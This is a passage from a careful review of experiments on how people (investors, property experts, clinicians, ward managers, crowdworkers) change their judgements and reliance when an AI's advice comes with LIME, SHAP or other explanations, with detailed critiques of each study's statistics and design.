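Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, measured how people weighed features before and after working with an AI. They ran an investment game with LIME explanations for 607 members of the public, and a property-pricing task with SHAP explanations for 153 professionals.

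In the game, an investor has 10 units of money and decides whether to hand them to a borrower. If the borrower repays, the investor ends up with 20 units; otherwise, with nothing. The borrowers were real people who had decided whether to repay in an earlier study. Investors saw ten traits of each borrower, such as competitiveness, patience and agreeableness. The researchers chose traits with no obvious link to repayment so that few investors would start with strong opinions.

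Participants first made ten decisions alone. They then made 20 decisions about new borrowers with an AI's prediction, and finally decided again about the original ten without help. During the middle stage, 301 participants also saw LIME explanations, with a green bar for each trait that favoured repayment and a red bar for each that counted against it. The other 306 saw only the prediction. Participants did not find out between rounds whether their investments had paid off.

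The researchers used regression to estimate how strongly each trait influenced the decision to invest. In the LIME explanations, competitiveness weighed heavily against repayment and patience heavily in favour. Beyond any effect of the prediction itself, seeing the explanations increased the weight that investors gave to competitiveness by 240% and to patience by 95%. These percentages are large partly because investors had initially relied much more on agreeableness. The explanations showed that agreeableness hardly affected the AI's predictions, and investors who saw them gave it 45% less weight.

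Some of these changes persisted after investors no longer had the AI. In the final stage, among investors who had seen explanations, the weight on competitiveness was 149% higher and the weight on patience 59% higher, while agreeableness had returned to roughly its original weight. Investors who had seen only predictions showed no significant lasting change.

The explanations also reduced the weight people gave to the AI's predictions by 27%. Burkart and colleagues found the opposite with LIME in their grading task. Investors did not seem to think the AI was worse when it gave explanations, since they guessed that it was right 71.8% of the time, compared with 70.6% in the prediction-only condition. They seem instead to have reacted to particular bars in the explanations. When the AI predicted that one of the most competitive borrowers would repay, investors refused 46.5% of the time with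 explanations and 21.2% without them.

These refusals were usually mistakes. The AI's repayment prediction already reflected competitiveness, so investors who refused because of the long red bar were counting the trait twice. Investors made the right decision about these borrowers 53.5% of the time with explanations and 78.9% without. Across all borrowers in the middle stage, the figures were 57.5% and 63.1%, and a similar gap remained after the AI was removed.

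The size of this loss depends on how many borrowers in the game repay. Nearly four in five did, so an investor who trusted everyone would have been right more often than the AI, whose accuracy was about 69%. Anything that made investors more suspicious was therefore likely to cost them money. If fewer borrowers had repaid, the same red bars might have saved investors money.

### Property experts and SHAP values in euros

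The property study measured beliefs directly. According to the online appendix by Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, the researchers contacted about 6,000 people in the German property industry, including estate agents, valuers and developers. The 153 who took part had worked in the industry for an average of 13.8 years. They estimated asking prices per square metre for flats that differed only in city (Frankfurt or Cologne), whether they had a balcony, and whether the district had a low, average or high share of Green voters.

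For four flats, each expert used sliders to enter how many euros each of three attributes added to or took off the price, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then priced eight other flats with no help, with an AI's prediction, or with the prediction and SHAP values in euros for the three attributes. Afterwards they returned to the first four flats and used the sliders again, without help.

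Experts who had seen SHAP values changed their slider settings by an average of 299 euros per attribute, compared with 165 euros for those who had seen only predictions and 166 euros for those who had worked without AI. Experts who saw only predictions thus changed their beliefs about the attributes no more than those who had no AI.

To measure how far the changes went towards the SHAP values, the researchers treated each final belief as a weighted average:

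$$\text{final belief}=a\times\text{initial belief}+(1-a)\times\text{SHAP value}$$

The weight $1-a$ is like the weight of advice, but it applies to a belief about one feature instead of an answer to the whole case. The regression estimate for the effect of seeing SHAP on this weight was about 0.25, with a 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.35. At a weight of 0.25, an expert who thought a balcony added 200 euros and then saw a SHAP value of 600 euros would revise that to 300 euros.

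The similarity between the two tasks may have made the effect larger. Experts saw contributions in euros and then had to enter contributions in euros for the same attributes. They also had a reason to use any numbers they remembered, because each estimate within 500 euros of the true price earned a point and the ten highest scorers won 100 euros each. An expert could copy a remembered number without changing their understanding of the market.

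Bauer and colleagues therefore asked for one more price, for a flat in Chemnitz, a mid-sized eastern German city where, according to their analysis, different features drive prices. Experts who had seen SHAP values gave average prices of 3,140 euros in districts with few Green voters and 6,092 in districts with many. Those who had seen only predictions gave 5,141 and 4,600, respectively. The SHAP group's gap runs in the same direction as the SHAP values for Frankfurt and Cologne, which had added about 652 euros for a high Green share and subtracted about 613 for a low one. These experts had apparently applied what they saw to a market the AI had no data on.

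The effect is suspiciously large, however. The gap of 2,952 euros between the two kinds of district is more than twice the 1,265 euros that the SHAP values implied for two much more expensive cities. Each expert priced only one Chemnitz flat, so if the researchers divided them evenly, each average comes from about 17 people. The difference for districts with many Green voters was significant only at the 10% level. Some carry-over seems likely, but its size is very uncertain. The experts' accuracy did not differ reliably between conditions.

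The investment game and the property task both tested for lasting change within a single session. The game took participants an average of 27 minutes, so the experiment shows that new beliefs survive the removal of the AI, but not whether they last a week. What people learn can also be wrong even when the AI's advice is right. *Don't be Fooled* (2024), which used an image task without SHAP, found that incorrect explanations beside correct advice led people to adopt flawed strategies, which hindered them once they worked without the AI.

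### Do people discount explanations they disagree with?

Bauer and colleagues interpret the changes in both experiments as confirmation bias. In the game, investors already thought that competitive borrowers were less likely to repay, and the explanations strengthened this belief. The explanations contradicted the investors' reliance on agreeableness, but that reliance came back as soon as they no longer had the AI.

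This evidence is weak because it rests on a comparison of three traits, and because a short bar only mildly contradicts the investor's belief. A short bar means that agreeableness had little influence on the prediction for that borrower, whereas a long bar in the unexpected direction would have contradicted the belief directly.

The property study is a better test. The researchers counted a SHAP value as confirming an expert's belief if the two had the same sign, which was the case about half the time. They then estimated how strongly SHAP values pulled the final beliefs of the experts who had seen them, with 1 meaning that final beliefs moved euro for euro with the SHAP values:

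| Confidence in initial belief | Pull when signs differ | Pull when signs match | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All beliefs | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.17 (0.05 to 0.28) |
| Low (below 4) | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.11 (−0.04 to 0.26) |
| High (4 or 5) | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.49) |

Experts gave less weight to SHAP values whose sign contradicted their own beliefs. Confident experts discounted these values more than other experts did, but even they moved a little towards them. When the signs matched, SHAP values influenced experts equally whether or not they had been confident.

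The evidence that confidence makes people more biased is less certain. The estimated bias was 0.19 larger for confident beliefs than for less confident ones, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.12, so it could be due to chance. The 708 answers in this analysis also came from only 59 experts. And an explanation can count as "confirming" a belief even when the two numbers are far apart. If an expert thinks a balcony adds 100 euros and sees a SHAP value of 600, the belief counts as confirmed. Bauer and colleagues tried a stricter definition based on the distance between the two numbers and report that their main findings held.

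Contradictory explanations can also affect people's confidence in themselves. Von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) let experts delegate prediction tasks to an AI, and first explained the AI's overall logic to some of them. This differs from a SHAP explanation of a single case. The explanations helped experts judge their own ability more accurately and made them delegate more often and more effectively. They helped mainly when they showed experts that the AI's logic differed from their own, which reduced overconfidence. The working-paper version, *Knowing (Not) to Know*, adds that confidence may also fall in people who are performing well.

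The counsellors were less confident when SHAP listed none of the features they relied on, which may have been sensible. A counsellor who learns that the model reached its assessment for entirely unfamiliar reasons has some cause to wonder whether the model is wrong or they have missed something.

### When agreement is evidence

Bauer and colleagues argue that people who updated their beliefs rationally, following Bayes' rule, would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it agreed with them. That is true if they already know how reliable the explanation is. If they are unsure, what they already know about the subject is evidence about its reliability, and following Bayes' rule means using that evidence.

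Suppose an estate agent is 90% sure that a balcony raises the price, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI's explanations are reliable. A reliable explanation always gives the right sign, and an unreliable one gives a random sign. For the agent, the probability of a positive SHAP value for the balcony is then 0.9 if the explanation is reliable and 0.5 if it is not. After seeing a positive value, the agent should raise the estimated chance that the explanation is reliable to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 64%. After seeing a negative value, the agent should lower it to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 17%.

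An agent with no idea whether balconies raise prices would stay at 50% in both cases. The more confident rational readers are, therefore, the more heavily they should discount contradictions, which is the pattern Bauer and colleagues found. Their experts knew that the AI explained over 70% of the variation in prices in a test, but they received no feedback on its predictions and had little other evidence for judging how much a balcony contributes to the price. The results are thus compatible with both confirmation bias and reasonable caution.

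Agreement with a person's own belief is useful evidence only if that belief is well founded. The investors' distrust of competitive borrowers was a poor guide to repayment, because 77.4% of the most competitive borrowers repaid, compared with 79.8% of the others. When the red bars seemed to confirm this distrust, they reinforced a poor rule. Agreement is also weaker evidence if the person's belief and the model's output come from the same source. The counsellors' model was trained on historical data, and if those data came from the agency's own cases, the counsellors may have picked up the same patterns, including any misleading ones.

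*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, an online experiment with 200 people, supports the idea that knowledge makes explanations useful. When decisions were easy enough for people to work out the answer themselves, feature-based explanations reduced over-reliance. The benefit disappeared as decisions became harder, and on the hardest ones explanations may have increased over-reliance.

Wan and colleagues call the relative increase in counsellors' confidence "unwarranted", but they do not report whether the model's assessments were more accurate when its main features matched the ones counsellors relied on. If the assessments were more accurate in those cases, counsellors had good reason to be more confident in them. The agency could check this by comparing the assessments with who was still out of work a year later.

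## Doctors and nurses deciding on doses, referrals and rosters

Like employment counsellors and property experts, clinicians judge cases in a field they know well. Several experiments found that adding an explanation made little or no difference to how closely clinicians followed an AI's advice. However, none of these experiments used SHAP, and some had very small samples. Their explanations ranged from a list of a patient's most typical features to matching patches of ultrasound images.

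### Two drug doses for a patient with sepsis

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors had a median of 11 years' clinical experience. They read each patient's records on a computer and chose the next hour's doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Because doctors treat sepsis in widely different ways and there is no agreed right answer, the experiment could measure what influenced the doctors' doses but not whether those doses were right.

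Each doctor treated 16 patients. The first four were practice, and the other 12 came from a pool of 24 and were spread over four arms:

- The patient's data alone.
- The data and a plot of the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients.
- The data and the doses suggested by an AI.
- The data, the AI's doses and a list of five features as an explanation.

The AI was trained on the records of 17,083 patients. It assigned each new patient to one of 750 groups with similar readings and suggested doses for that group. The explanation listed the five features on which the patient was closest to the group's average. This showed why the patient was put in the group, but not why the group should receive those doses. For example, a normal temperature could be typical of many groups with different suggested doses. The list also didn't show how much each feature affected the suggested doses,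 or in which direction, so it was not a SHAP explanation, or even a feature attribution in the usual sense.

Because the doctors recorded no initial judgement, the researchers could not calculate a weight of advice. They instead compared the doses that different doctors chose for the same patient in different arms. If doctors without advice gave a patient 100 ml of fluid an hour on average, a dose of 190 ml and a dose of 10 ml would both count as a shift of 90. The average shifts, with p-values for the comparison with the first arm, were:

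| Information added to the patient's data | Shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (p = .872) | 0.04 (p = .201) |
| AI's doses | 90 (p = .002) | 0.05 (p = .010) |
| AI's doses and five features | 85 (p = .007) | 0.05 (p = .002) |

Part of a 90 ml shift is due to chance. Because the measure ignores direction, the average shift is positive even when the added information has no effect, as two groups of doctors will rarely agree exactly. Suppose doses for a patient have a standard deviation of 100 ml an hour and ten doctors see the patient in each arm. Chance alone would then make the two averages differ by about 36 ml. This may be why a shift of 70 ml had a p-value of .872. The size of a shift also doesn't show whether doctors moved towards the advice or away from it.

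Both AI arms differed reliably from the arm without advice, and showing the five features did not increase the shift for either drug. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the explanation added little to the influence of the AI's doses. However, the published p-values do not compare the two AI arms, so this conclusion rests on how similar the two shifts are. The doctors don't seem to have studied the list of features for long, since they averaged 83 seconds per patient with it and 79 seconds without it.

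### Risk estimates and cancer referrals

Studies of general practitioners (GPs) did record initial judgements. *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* (Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi, 2022) gave 157 GPs in England 20 descriptions of fictitious patients with possible symptoms of bowel cancer. The GPs estimated each patient's risk of cancer and rated how likely they were to make an urgent referral, from 1 (highly unlikely) to 5 (highly likely). They then saw an unnamed algorithm's risk estimate and answered again. The algorithm was QCancer, which some British practices already use. Its estimate came with no explanation of how the patient's features had contributed.

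The GPs changed their referral rating in 808 of 3,140 cases (26%). They switched from likely to unlikely, or the reverse, in only 95 cases (3%). That 3% is out of all cases, including those in which the GP had no reason to switch, so it doesn't measure how often GPs switched when they had a reason to.

The published totals allow a closer estimate. English guidelines set the threshold for referral at a cancer risk of 3%, so the researchers counted a decision as appropriate if it was on the same side of that threshold as the algorithm's estimate. In the 2,560 cases where the GP gave a definite answer both times, 635 answers were inappropriate before the GP saw the algorithm's estimate and 576 were afterwards. GPs switched 95 answers for a net improvement of 59, so 77 switches must have been in the right direction and 18 in the wrong one. They therefore corrected 12% of the initially inappropriate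 decisions and reversed about 1% of the appropriate ones. The 12% may understate how willing GPs were to take advice, because the researchers never told them about the threshold. A GP who saw an estimate of 2% might not have read it as advice against referral.

The algorithm had much more effect on the GPs' risk estimates, which moved about 10 percentage points towards the algorithm's on average. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, another study with GPs and a cancer risk calculator, found that GPs gave equal weight on average to their own estimates and the algorithm's. That is a weight of advice of about 0.5, slightly above the 0.48 that Bailey and colleagues found for advisers with a good description.

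A large change in estimated risk does not always change a decision. Suppose a GP refers anyone with a risk above 3%, puts a patient's risk at 20%, and learns that the algorithm puts it at 5%. Averaging the two estimates gives 12.5%, so the GP still refers the patient. This situation was common, since GPs' initial estimates were higher than the algorithm's in 70% of cases.

The GPs were also more cautious about dropping a referral than about making one. Their odds of changing a rating were 2.96 times as high when they had underestimated the risk as when they had overestimated it. For example, if they changed 20% of their overestimates, they would have changed about 43% of their underestimates. One GP wrote that a low estimate from the algorithm "doesn't really influence if I change my answers but a high likelihood does".

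Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025), in *Determinants of Physicians' Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*, gave similar cases to 200 GPs and asked how serious they considered different errors and how readily they accepted false alarms. They report that the algorithm influenced referrals, but that the doctors' own values still did too. An explanation of the risk score would not remove the influence of those values either, because it gives a GP no new reason to worry less about missing a cancer.

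In 2023, Pálfi, Arora, Prociuk and Kostopoulou tested a chart showing GPs the relative weight of each feature in an algorithm's estimate, based on the coefficients of its regression model. The chart was a feature attribution but not a SHAP plot, although SHAP values for simple linear models also depend on the coefficients. It did not improve GPs' trust in the algorithm or their uptake of its advice, according to Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*. Two of the original researchers co-wrote that paper, but it gives no figures, so we cannot tell from it how large an effect the experiment might have missed. The original team suspected that GPs had trouble understanding the chart.

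### Reasons for changing a nurse's shift

Ward managers who plan nurses' shifts can often check advice for themselves, because the whole roster is in front of them. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a planning tool with 16 hospital staff (12 ward managers or their assistants, and four nurses). The tool forecast staffing needs and suggested changes to the roster, such as giving a nurse a day off. It found these changes using rules that penalised overstaffing, understaffing and breaches of working-time limits.

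Participants accepted or declined six suggestions without explanations and six with them, in an order that varied between people. Each explanation was a short phrase, such as "reduction of overstaffing", that named the problem the suggested change would reduce most. The explanations did not use SHAP or any other feature attribution. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses.

When the suggestions had explanations, participants spent a median of 23.7% of their viewing time on the advice area of the screen, up from 18.8%. The share they spent on the roster fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Both differences were significant after correction for multiple tests. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the explanations reduced the need to check the roster by eye. But the explanations also added text to the advice area, so people would have spent longer there just to read it.

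Participants' decisions hardly changed. On average, they accepted 4.44 of the six suggestions without explanations and 4.50 with them (p = .729). Their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 5.69 without explanations and 5.75 with them (p = .890). They rated their confidence only once after each set of six suggestions, so these ratings can be used to compare the two versions of the tool but don't measure how confidence shifted within a decision.

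More confident participants accepted fewer suggestions (p = .023). They may have been confident in their own plan rather than in the AI's advice. If so, an explanation that made them surer of themselves could have lowered acceptance. Having to think aloud throughout may also have reduced the explanations' effect, because it probably encouraged participants to work out reasons for a suggestion even when the tool gave none.

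### Estimating the age of a fetus

Confidence did rise in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues. Ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. They worked in three stages at least a day apart, first alone, then with the AI's estimate, and then with the estimate and an explanation. After each estimate they rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

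The AI compared parts of a new image with parts of its training images. The explanation, summarized in the instructions as "this looks like that", showed these matches with heat maps. A clinician could see, for example, which region resembled a region in an earlier image of a fetus of known age. Unlike SHAP values, these matches did not give each input a share of the prediction.

| | Alone | With AI's estimate | With explanation added |
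|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (days) | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Answers within the AI's age range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The last rise in confidence was significant (p = .014), but the changes in weight of advice (p = .58), agreement (p = .77) and error (p = .6) were not. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that explanations increased confidence but did not significantly affect reliance.

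This contrast is due in large part to the statistical tests. With ten people, the test used for confidence cannot give a p-value below about .002, yet the study reports one far below .001 for the first rise. The analysis must therefore have treated the 650 pairs of ratings as independent, although each clinician supplied 65 of them, and this makes small changes look more certain than they are. For weight of advice, the analysis compared ten averages with ten averages as if they came from different people, which makes a change harder to detect. The sizes of the changes do not suggest a contrast. Both measures rose by 0.06, confidence on a scale from 1 to 5 and weight of advice on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1.

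The study also doesn't show that the explanations caused either change. As in Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, everyone saw the explanation last, and no group made a third attempt without it. Nicolson and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have been more confident simply because they were doing the task for the third time.

Individual clinicians responded very differently, which the averages do not show. After the explanations appeared, one clinician's agreement with the AI rose from 49% to 98%, and their average error fell by 7.1 days. This clinician wrote that seeing where the model was looking had improved their trust and understanding. Another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their average error rose by 4.4 days. This clinician wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Two others agreed with the AI every time at both stages.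 Six of the ten clinicians became more accurate and four became less accurate. The average effect can therefore be near zero even when people respond strongly in opposite directions. However, each clinician completed each stage only once, so some of these changes may have been random variation.

### Do ratings of usefulness predict behaviour?

The intensive care doctors did not find the explanations very useful. On a scale from 1 to 5, doctors in training gave them an average of 2.22, and senior doctors gave them 1.97. These ratings did not correlate with how closely the doctors' prescriptions matched the AI's doses when they saw an explanation. Nagendran and colleagues therefore doubt that self-reports are a valid way to evaluate explanations.

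The comparison is only an indirect test, because a doctor who would have chosen the AI's dose anyway counts as following it closely, even if the explanation made no difference. A better measure would be how much closer each doctor came to the AI's dose with the explanation than without it. That would be hard to estimate here, because each doctor saw few patients in each arm and never saw the same patient twice.

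Nicolson and colleagues had each clinician's results from before and after the explanations, so they could make this kind of comparison. Clinicians who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to have larger reductions in error (r = −0.74, p = .014). With ten people, the 95% confidence interval for this correlation runs from about −0.93 to −0.21, so the link could be very strong or fairly weak. One exception was the clinician whose error rose most, by 4.6 days, who wrote that it was "interesting seeing visually" how the AI had reached its answer.

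The two findings are compatible because the studies compared ratings with different outcomes. The sonographers' ratings tracked the change in their accuracy. The AI's average error was 9.4 days, much lower than theirs, so anyone who found the explanations helpful and therefore followed the AI more closely was likely to improve. In the intensive care study, nobody could say which doses were better, so the study compared ratings with how close the doses were to the AI's advice.

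Other studies have found that clinicians can like explanations or rate an algorithm more highly without changing their decisions. Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi told half of their GPs how researchers had developed and tested the algorithm and how accurate it was. These GPs later rated it 0.36 points higher on a seven-point scale, but the information had no detectable effect on their decisions. The ward staff in Rollwagen and colleagues' study generally liked the explanations but did not accept more suggestions. Rago and colleagues report that healthcare providers in an experiment by Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues preferred to have explanations but were not very satisfied with the ones they saw.

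### Why did the explanations change so little?

Small samples are part of the answer. The table gives rough 95% confidence intervals for what the explanation added in three of the experiments:

| Experiment | Measure | Advice alone | With explanation | Interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagendran and colleagues | Shift in fluid dose (ml per hour) | 90 | 85 | −47 to +37 |
| Rollwagen and colleagues | Suggestions accepted, out of six | 4.44 | 4.50 | −0.8 to +0.9 |
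| Nicolson and colleagues | Weight of advice | 0.65 | 0.71 | −0.16 to +0.28 |

The first interval assumes that the published standard deviations describe variation across the 24 patients, and the second assumes a correlation of 0.5 between a person's results with and without explanations. All three intervals include effects large enough to matter. In Burkart and colleagues' grading task, LIME explanations for individual students were associated with a rise of 0.14 in weight of advice, well inside the sonographers' interval.

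The samples were large enough to detect some effects, however. When Rollwagen and colleagues added uncertainty bands to the staffing forecasts, average confidence among the same 16 people fell from 5.00 to 3.94 (p = .006). The explanations of the advice evidently had a much smaller effect on confidence, if any.

Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the AI's doses alone may already have persuaded most of the doctors who were open to persuasion. This could also be true of some sonographers, since the two who always agreed with the AI could not have agreed more. It seems less likely for the GPs. In Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi's experiment, GPs corrected only 12% of their inappropriate decisions after seeing the score. If GPs responded similarly in the later experiment, the chart of feature weights could still have increased uptake considerably. Ward staff could also have accepted more suggestions,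 since they declined about a quarter of those they saw without explanations.

These experiments offer little evidence that expertise makes people less responsive. Among the intensive care doctors, years of experience had no relation to how closely they followed the AI on fluid. On vasopressors, more experienced doctors were slightly closer to the AI's dose (p = .047), but experience accounted for less than 1% of the variation. The doctors ranged from juniors to consultants, but all had worked in adult intensive care for at least four months, so the study did not test complete novices. In a chest X-ray experiment that Nicolson and colleagues cite, explanations helped doctors who were not specialists in the task but did not significantly help those who were. The sonographers are hard to classify as specialists or non-specialists, because they normally calculate a fetus's age from measurements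 and nobody trains to judge it by eye. Bauer and colleagues' property experts did revise their beliefs when they saw SHAP values.

Most of the explanations contained little information. The doctors' list did not connect the patient's features to the dose, and "reduction of overstaffing" repeated what ward managers could often see on the roster. The GPs' chart contained more information, but they may not have understood it. A SHAP plot might not have solved that problem, since the medical students whom Rago and colleagues tested did no better than chance at picking the correct description of a SHAP chart's percentages. Better explanations would not necessarily have changed people's answers more. In a non-medical experiment that Nagendran and colleagues cite, people shifted more towards the AI's answer when it came with an explanation, but good explanations had no more effect than poor ones.

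Several of the intensive care doctors objected that the listed features made no physiological sense. An AI may be useful partly because it detects patterns that doctors don't notice, and an accurate explanation of such a pattern will look odd to them. If they judge explanations by how familiar the reasons are, as the property experts seem to have done, they will be least persuaded in the cases where the AI could help them most.

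## Switching answers when predicting student drop-out

Explanations made little difference to how clinicians responded to an AI's advice. Spillner and colleagues report a much larger effect among members of the public. Those who saw a bar chart of SHAP values with the prediction were about twice as likely to give up their own answer as those who saw the prediction alone. However, the two groups also worked with different AIs, so the chart may not explain the difference.

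### One prediction in four formats

Participants predicted whether students at a Portuguese university would graduate or drop out, supposedly so that the university could offer extra help to those likely to leave. They saw a table of facts about each student, including grades, credits, family background, tuition payments and debts. For each of 15 students, they recorded an initial judgement, saw the AI's prediction and gave a final answer. The AI was right about 11 of the 15, but participants never found out which ones.

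The researchers recruited participants on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Their analysis covers 283 people with an average age of 28. Many were students themselves, but none reported a job that would make them an expert in student support. Each person saw the AI's predictions in one of four formats:

- The prediction alone (72 people).
- The prediction with highlighting, which coloured the influential facts in the student's table green or red (74 people).
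- The prediction with a bar chart, which showed how far the most relevant features raised or lowered the student's chance of graduating (63 people).
- The prediction with a text about the same features (74 people).

ChatGPT wrote the text explanations from the feature values and added possible reasons for them, although Spillner and colleagues write that the three kinds of explanation had the same content. One text gave the unemployment rate when the student enrolled and added that a stable economy might have helped the student find part-time work. It also attributed a small negative effect of being male to "societal and behavioral factors". SHAP values contain no such reasons, so any effect of the text could come from ChatGPT's additions.

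In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people gave higher ratings for understanding and trust when an explanation chart came with text from a language model than when they saw the chart alone. These ratings are not evidence that the text changed people's answers.

### How often people switched

When the AI disagreed with their initial judgement, participants switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. The researchers compared the formats with a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of an outcome. The model accounted for differences in how readily participants switched and how hard each student was to judge.

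| Format | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Chance of switching in the reference case |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 1 | 36% |
| Highlighting | 1.5 (0.6 to 3.4) | 46% |
| Bar chart | 4.9 (1.2 to 20.7) | 74% |
| Text | 6.5 (2.0 to 21.7) | 79% |

The reference case is a person with no AI experience who saw only the prediction, with the model's other variables set to zero. The odds of this person switching answers were 0.574, a probability of 36%. With a bar chart, the probability was 74%.

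This doubling is a very rough estimate. With the 36% held fixed, the interval for the bar chart runs from a 40% to a 92% chance of switching. The 36% is uncertain too, but the paper does not show by how much. Its interval for the reference odds (3.2 to 5.3) must be a mistake, because it does not contain the estimated odds of 0.574.

The odds ratios in the table describe only people with no AI experience, because the model let the effect of each format vary with that experience. The published switch rates imply that these people accounted for about a fifth of the disagreements, or only about 15 people per format if they were spread evenly.

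The text had much less effect on people with AI experience. Experience multiplied the odds ratio for text by 0.28 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.88), reducing it from 6.5 to 1.8. Their estimated chance of switching was 31% with the prediction alone and 46% with the text. For the bar chart, the paper reports only that the difference between experienced and inexperienced people was not significant.

### Two rounds and two AIs

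The most serious problem is that Spillner and colleagues collected the data in two rounds and changed the AI between them. Participants in the first round saw either the prediction alone or the highlighting, and those in the second saw either the bar chart or the text.

The first AI was simulated. The researchers wanted an AI that was good but imperfect, but even simple models got more than 95% of the students right. They therefore decided in advance what the AI would predict for each student, including four wrong predictions. To produce the highlighting, they calculated how well each fact about the student fitted the chosen prediction. The colours looked like a feature attribution, but no model had made the predictions they appeared to explain.

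For the second round, the researchers trained a real model, limiting its training so that it would also predict 11 of the 15 students correctly. They calculated the explanations with the SHAP software. Only the bar chart showed participants SHAP values directly.

The two AIs were equally accurate, but they may have made different mistakes. A trained model is likely to be wrong about students with ambiguous records, and people are unsure about those students too. Mistakes that researchers choose by hand could contradict an obviously strong or weak record. People would probably accept the trained model's mistakes more readily, even without an explanation. The regression adjusts for how hard each student was to judge, but this can't account for the two AIs making different predictions about the same student.

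Only comparisons within a round avoid this problem, and they show no clear effect of format. In the first round, the odds of switching were 1.5 times as high with highlighting as with the prediction alone, but the interval for this ratio includes 1. In the second, the odds were about 1.3 times as high with the text as with the bar chart, but the intervals for both formats are so wide that there may be no difference. The large increase in switching appears only in comparisons between people from different rounds.

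The second round had no prediction-only condition, so we can't tell how often people would have followed the trained model without an explanation. If they would have switched 60% of the time instead of 36%, the odds ratio for the bar chart would be about 1.9 instead of 4.9. At 74%, the chart would have had no effect. Showing another group of 75 people the trained model's predictions alone would have given a much better estimate of the chart's effect than any statistical adjustment can.

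Exclusions could also have distorted the results for the bar chart. In each format, 75 people completed the study. Exclusions removed 12 people from the bar-chart group and one from the text group, a split that would rarely happen by chance. These 13 people are 8.7% of the second round, the same share that failed a standard attention question in the final questionnaire. If the chart bored or confused some participants and the researchers removed them, the remaining 63 may have been unusually attentive.

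Finally, the analysis was exploratory. The researchers designed the study to answer other questions about trust, and analyzed switching and reading times after noticing how little time people spent on the explanations. An exploratory analysis needs stronger evidence because it could find many possible patterns. The interval for the bar chart implies a p-value of about .03. Correcting only for the three comparisons with the prediction-only group would raise it to about .09, which is not significant. The result for the text would remain significant after the same correction, but it has the same problem with the two rounds.

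### Did people switch at the right times?

When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. They could therefore tell good predictions from bad ones to some extent, but they still rejected about half of the corrections they needed.

Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% before they saw the AI's prediction to 72.3% afterwards, close to the 73% they would have achieved by accepting every prediction. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) cite warnings from several studies against interpreting such gains as better thinking.

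The switch rates for some subgroups show why. The last column of this table applies the published rates to 100 disagreements, assuming that the AI was right in 60 of them, roughly the proportion that the overall results imply.

| Group | Switched when AI was right | Switched when AI was wrong | Correct final answers per 100 disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 48% | 34% | 55 |
| Text, no AI experience | 76.7% | 73.3% | 57 |
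| Text, AI experience | 51.1% | 36.9% | 56 |
| Bar chart, AI experience | 53.0% | 59.0% | 48 |

Inexperienced people who read the text switched about three-quarters of the time, whether the AI was right or wrong. They would still get slightly more answers right than the average participant, because the AI was right in most disagreements. Experienced people who read the text were more selective than inexperienced people who read it, but no more selective than participants in general.

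Experienced people who saw a bar chart switched answers slightly more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right. This small gap could be due to chance, but there is no sign that SHAP values helped them spot the AI's mistakes. Spillner and colleagues did not test any of these subgroup differences statistically, and the rates for inexperienced people again come from very few participants.

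Experience with AI therefore seems to have made people more sceptical without making them much better at judging the AI's predictions. Across all formats, experienced people followed wrong predictions less often than inexperienced people (32.3% against 40.2%), but they also followed correct predictions less often (47.1% against 51.0%).

### How much did people read?

Many participants can't have studied the explanations closely. In 44.8% of cases, they took less than five seconds to give a final answer after seeing the AI's prediction. The median was 5.9 seconds.

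In the researchers' model, a participant who saw only a prediction and disagreed with it took about 4 seconds. Highlighting increased that to 7.6 seconds, the bar chart to 13 and the text to 16. The example text in the paper has about 260 words, which would take a typical adult about a minute to read, so most participants must have skimmed.

Participants also took only 54% as long over their final answer when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. People have little reason to find out how the AI reached its answer when that answer matches their own.

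As a hidden test in the second round, the researchers placed an instruction inside one explanation that told participants to choose the wrong answer for that student, against both the data and the AI's prediction. Only 13% did so, which the researchers at first took to mean that hardly anyone was engaging with the task. But they had put the instruction in the easiest of the 15 cases, where every participant had already given the right answer and the AI agreed. The test shows that people rarely read an explanation in full when they have no use for it, but it gives little evidence of how they read one that contradicts them. Some participants may also have read the instruction and refused to enter an answer they knew was wrong.

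Final answers given within two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds. This doesn't mean that reading explanations made people's answers worse, because people spent longer when the AI disagreed with them, and in those cases either the person or the AI had to be wrong.

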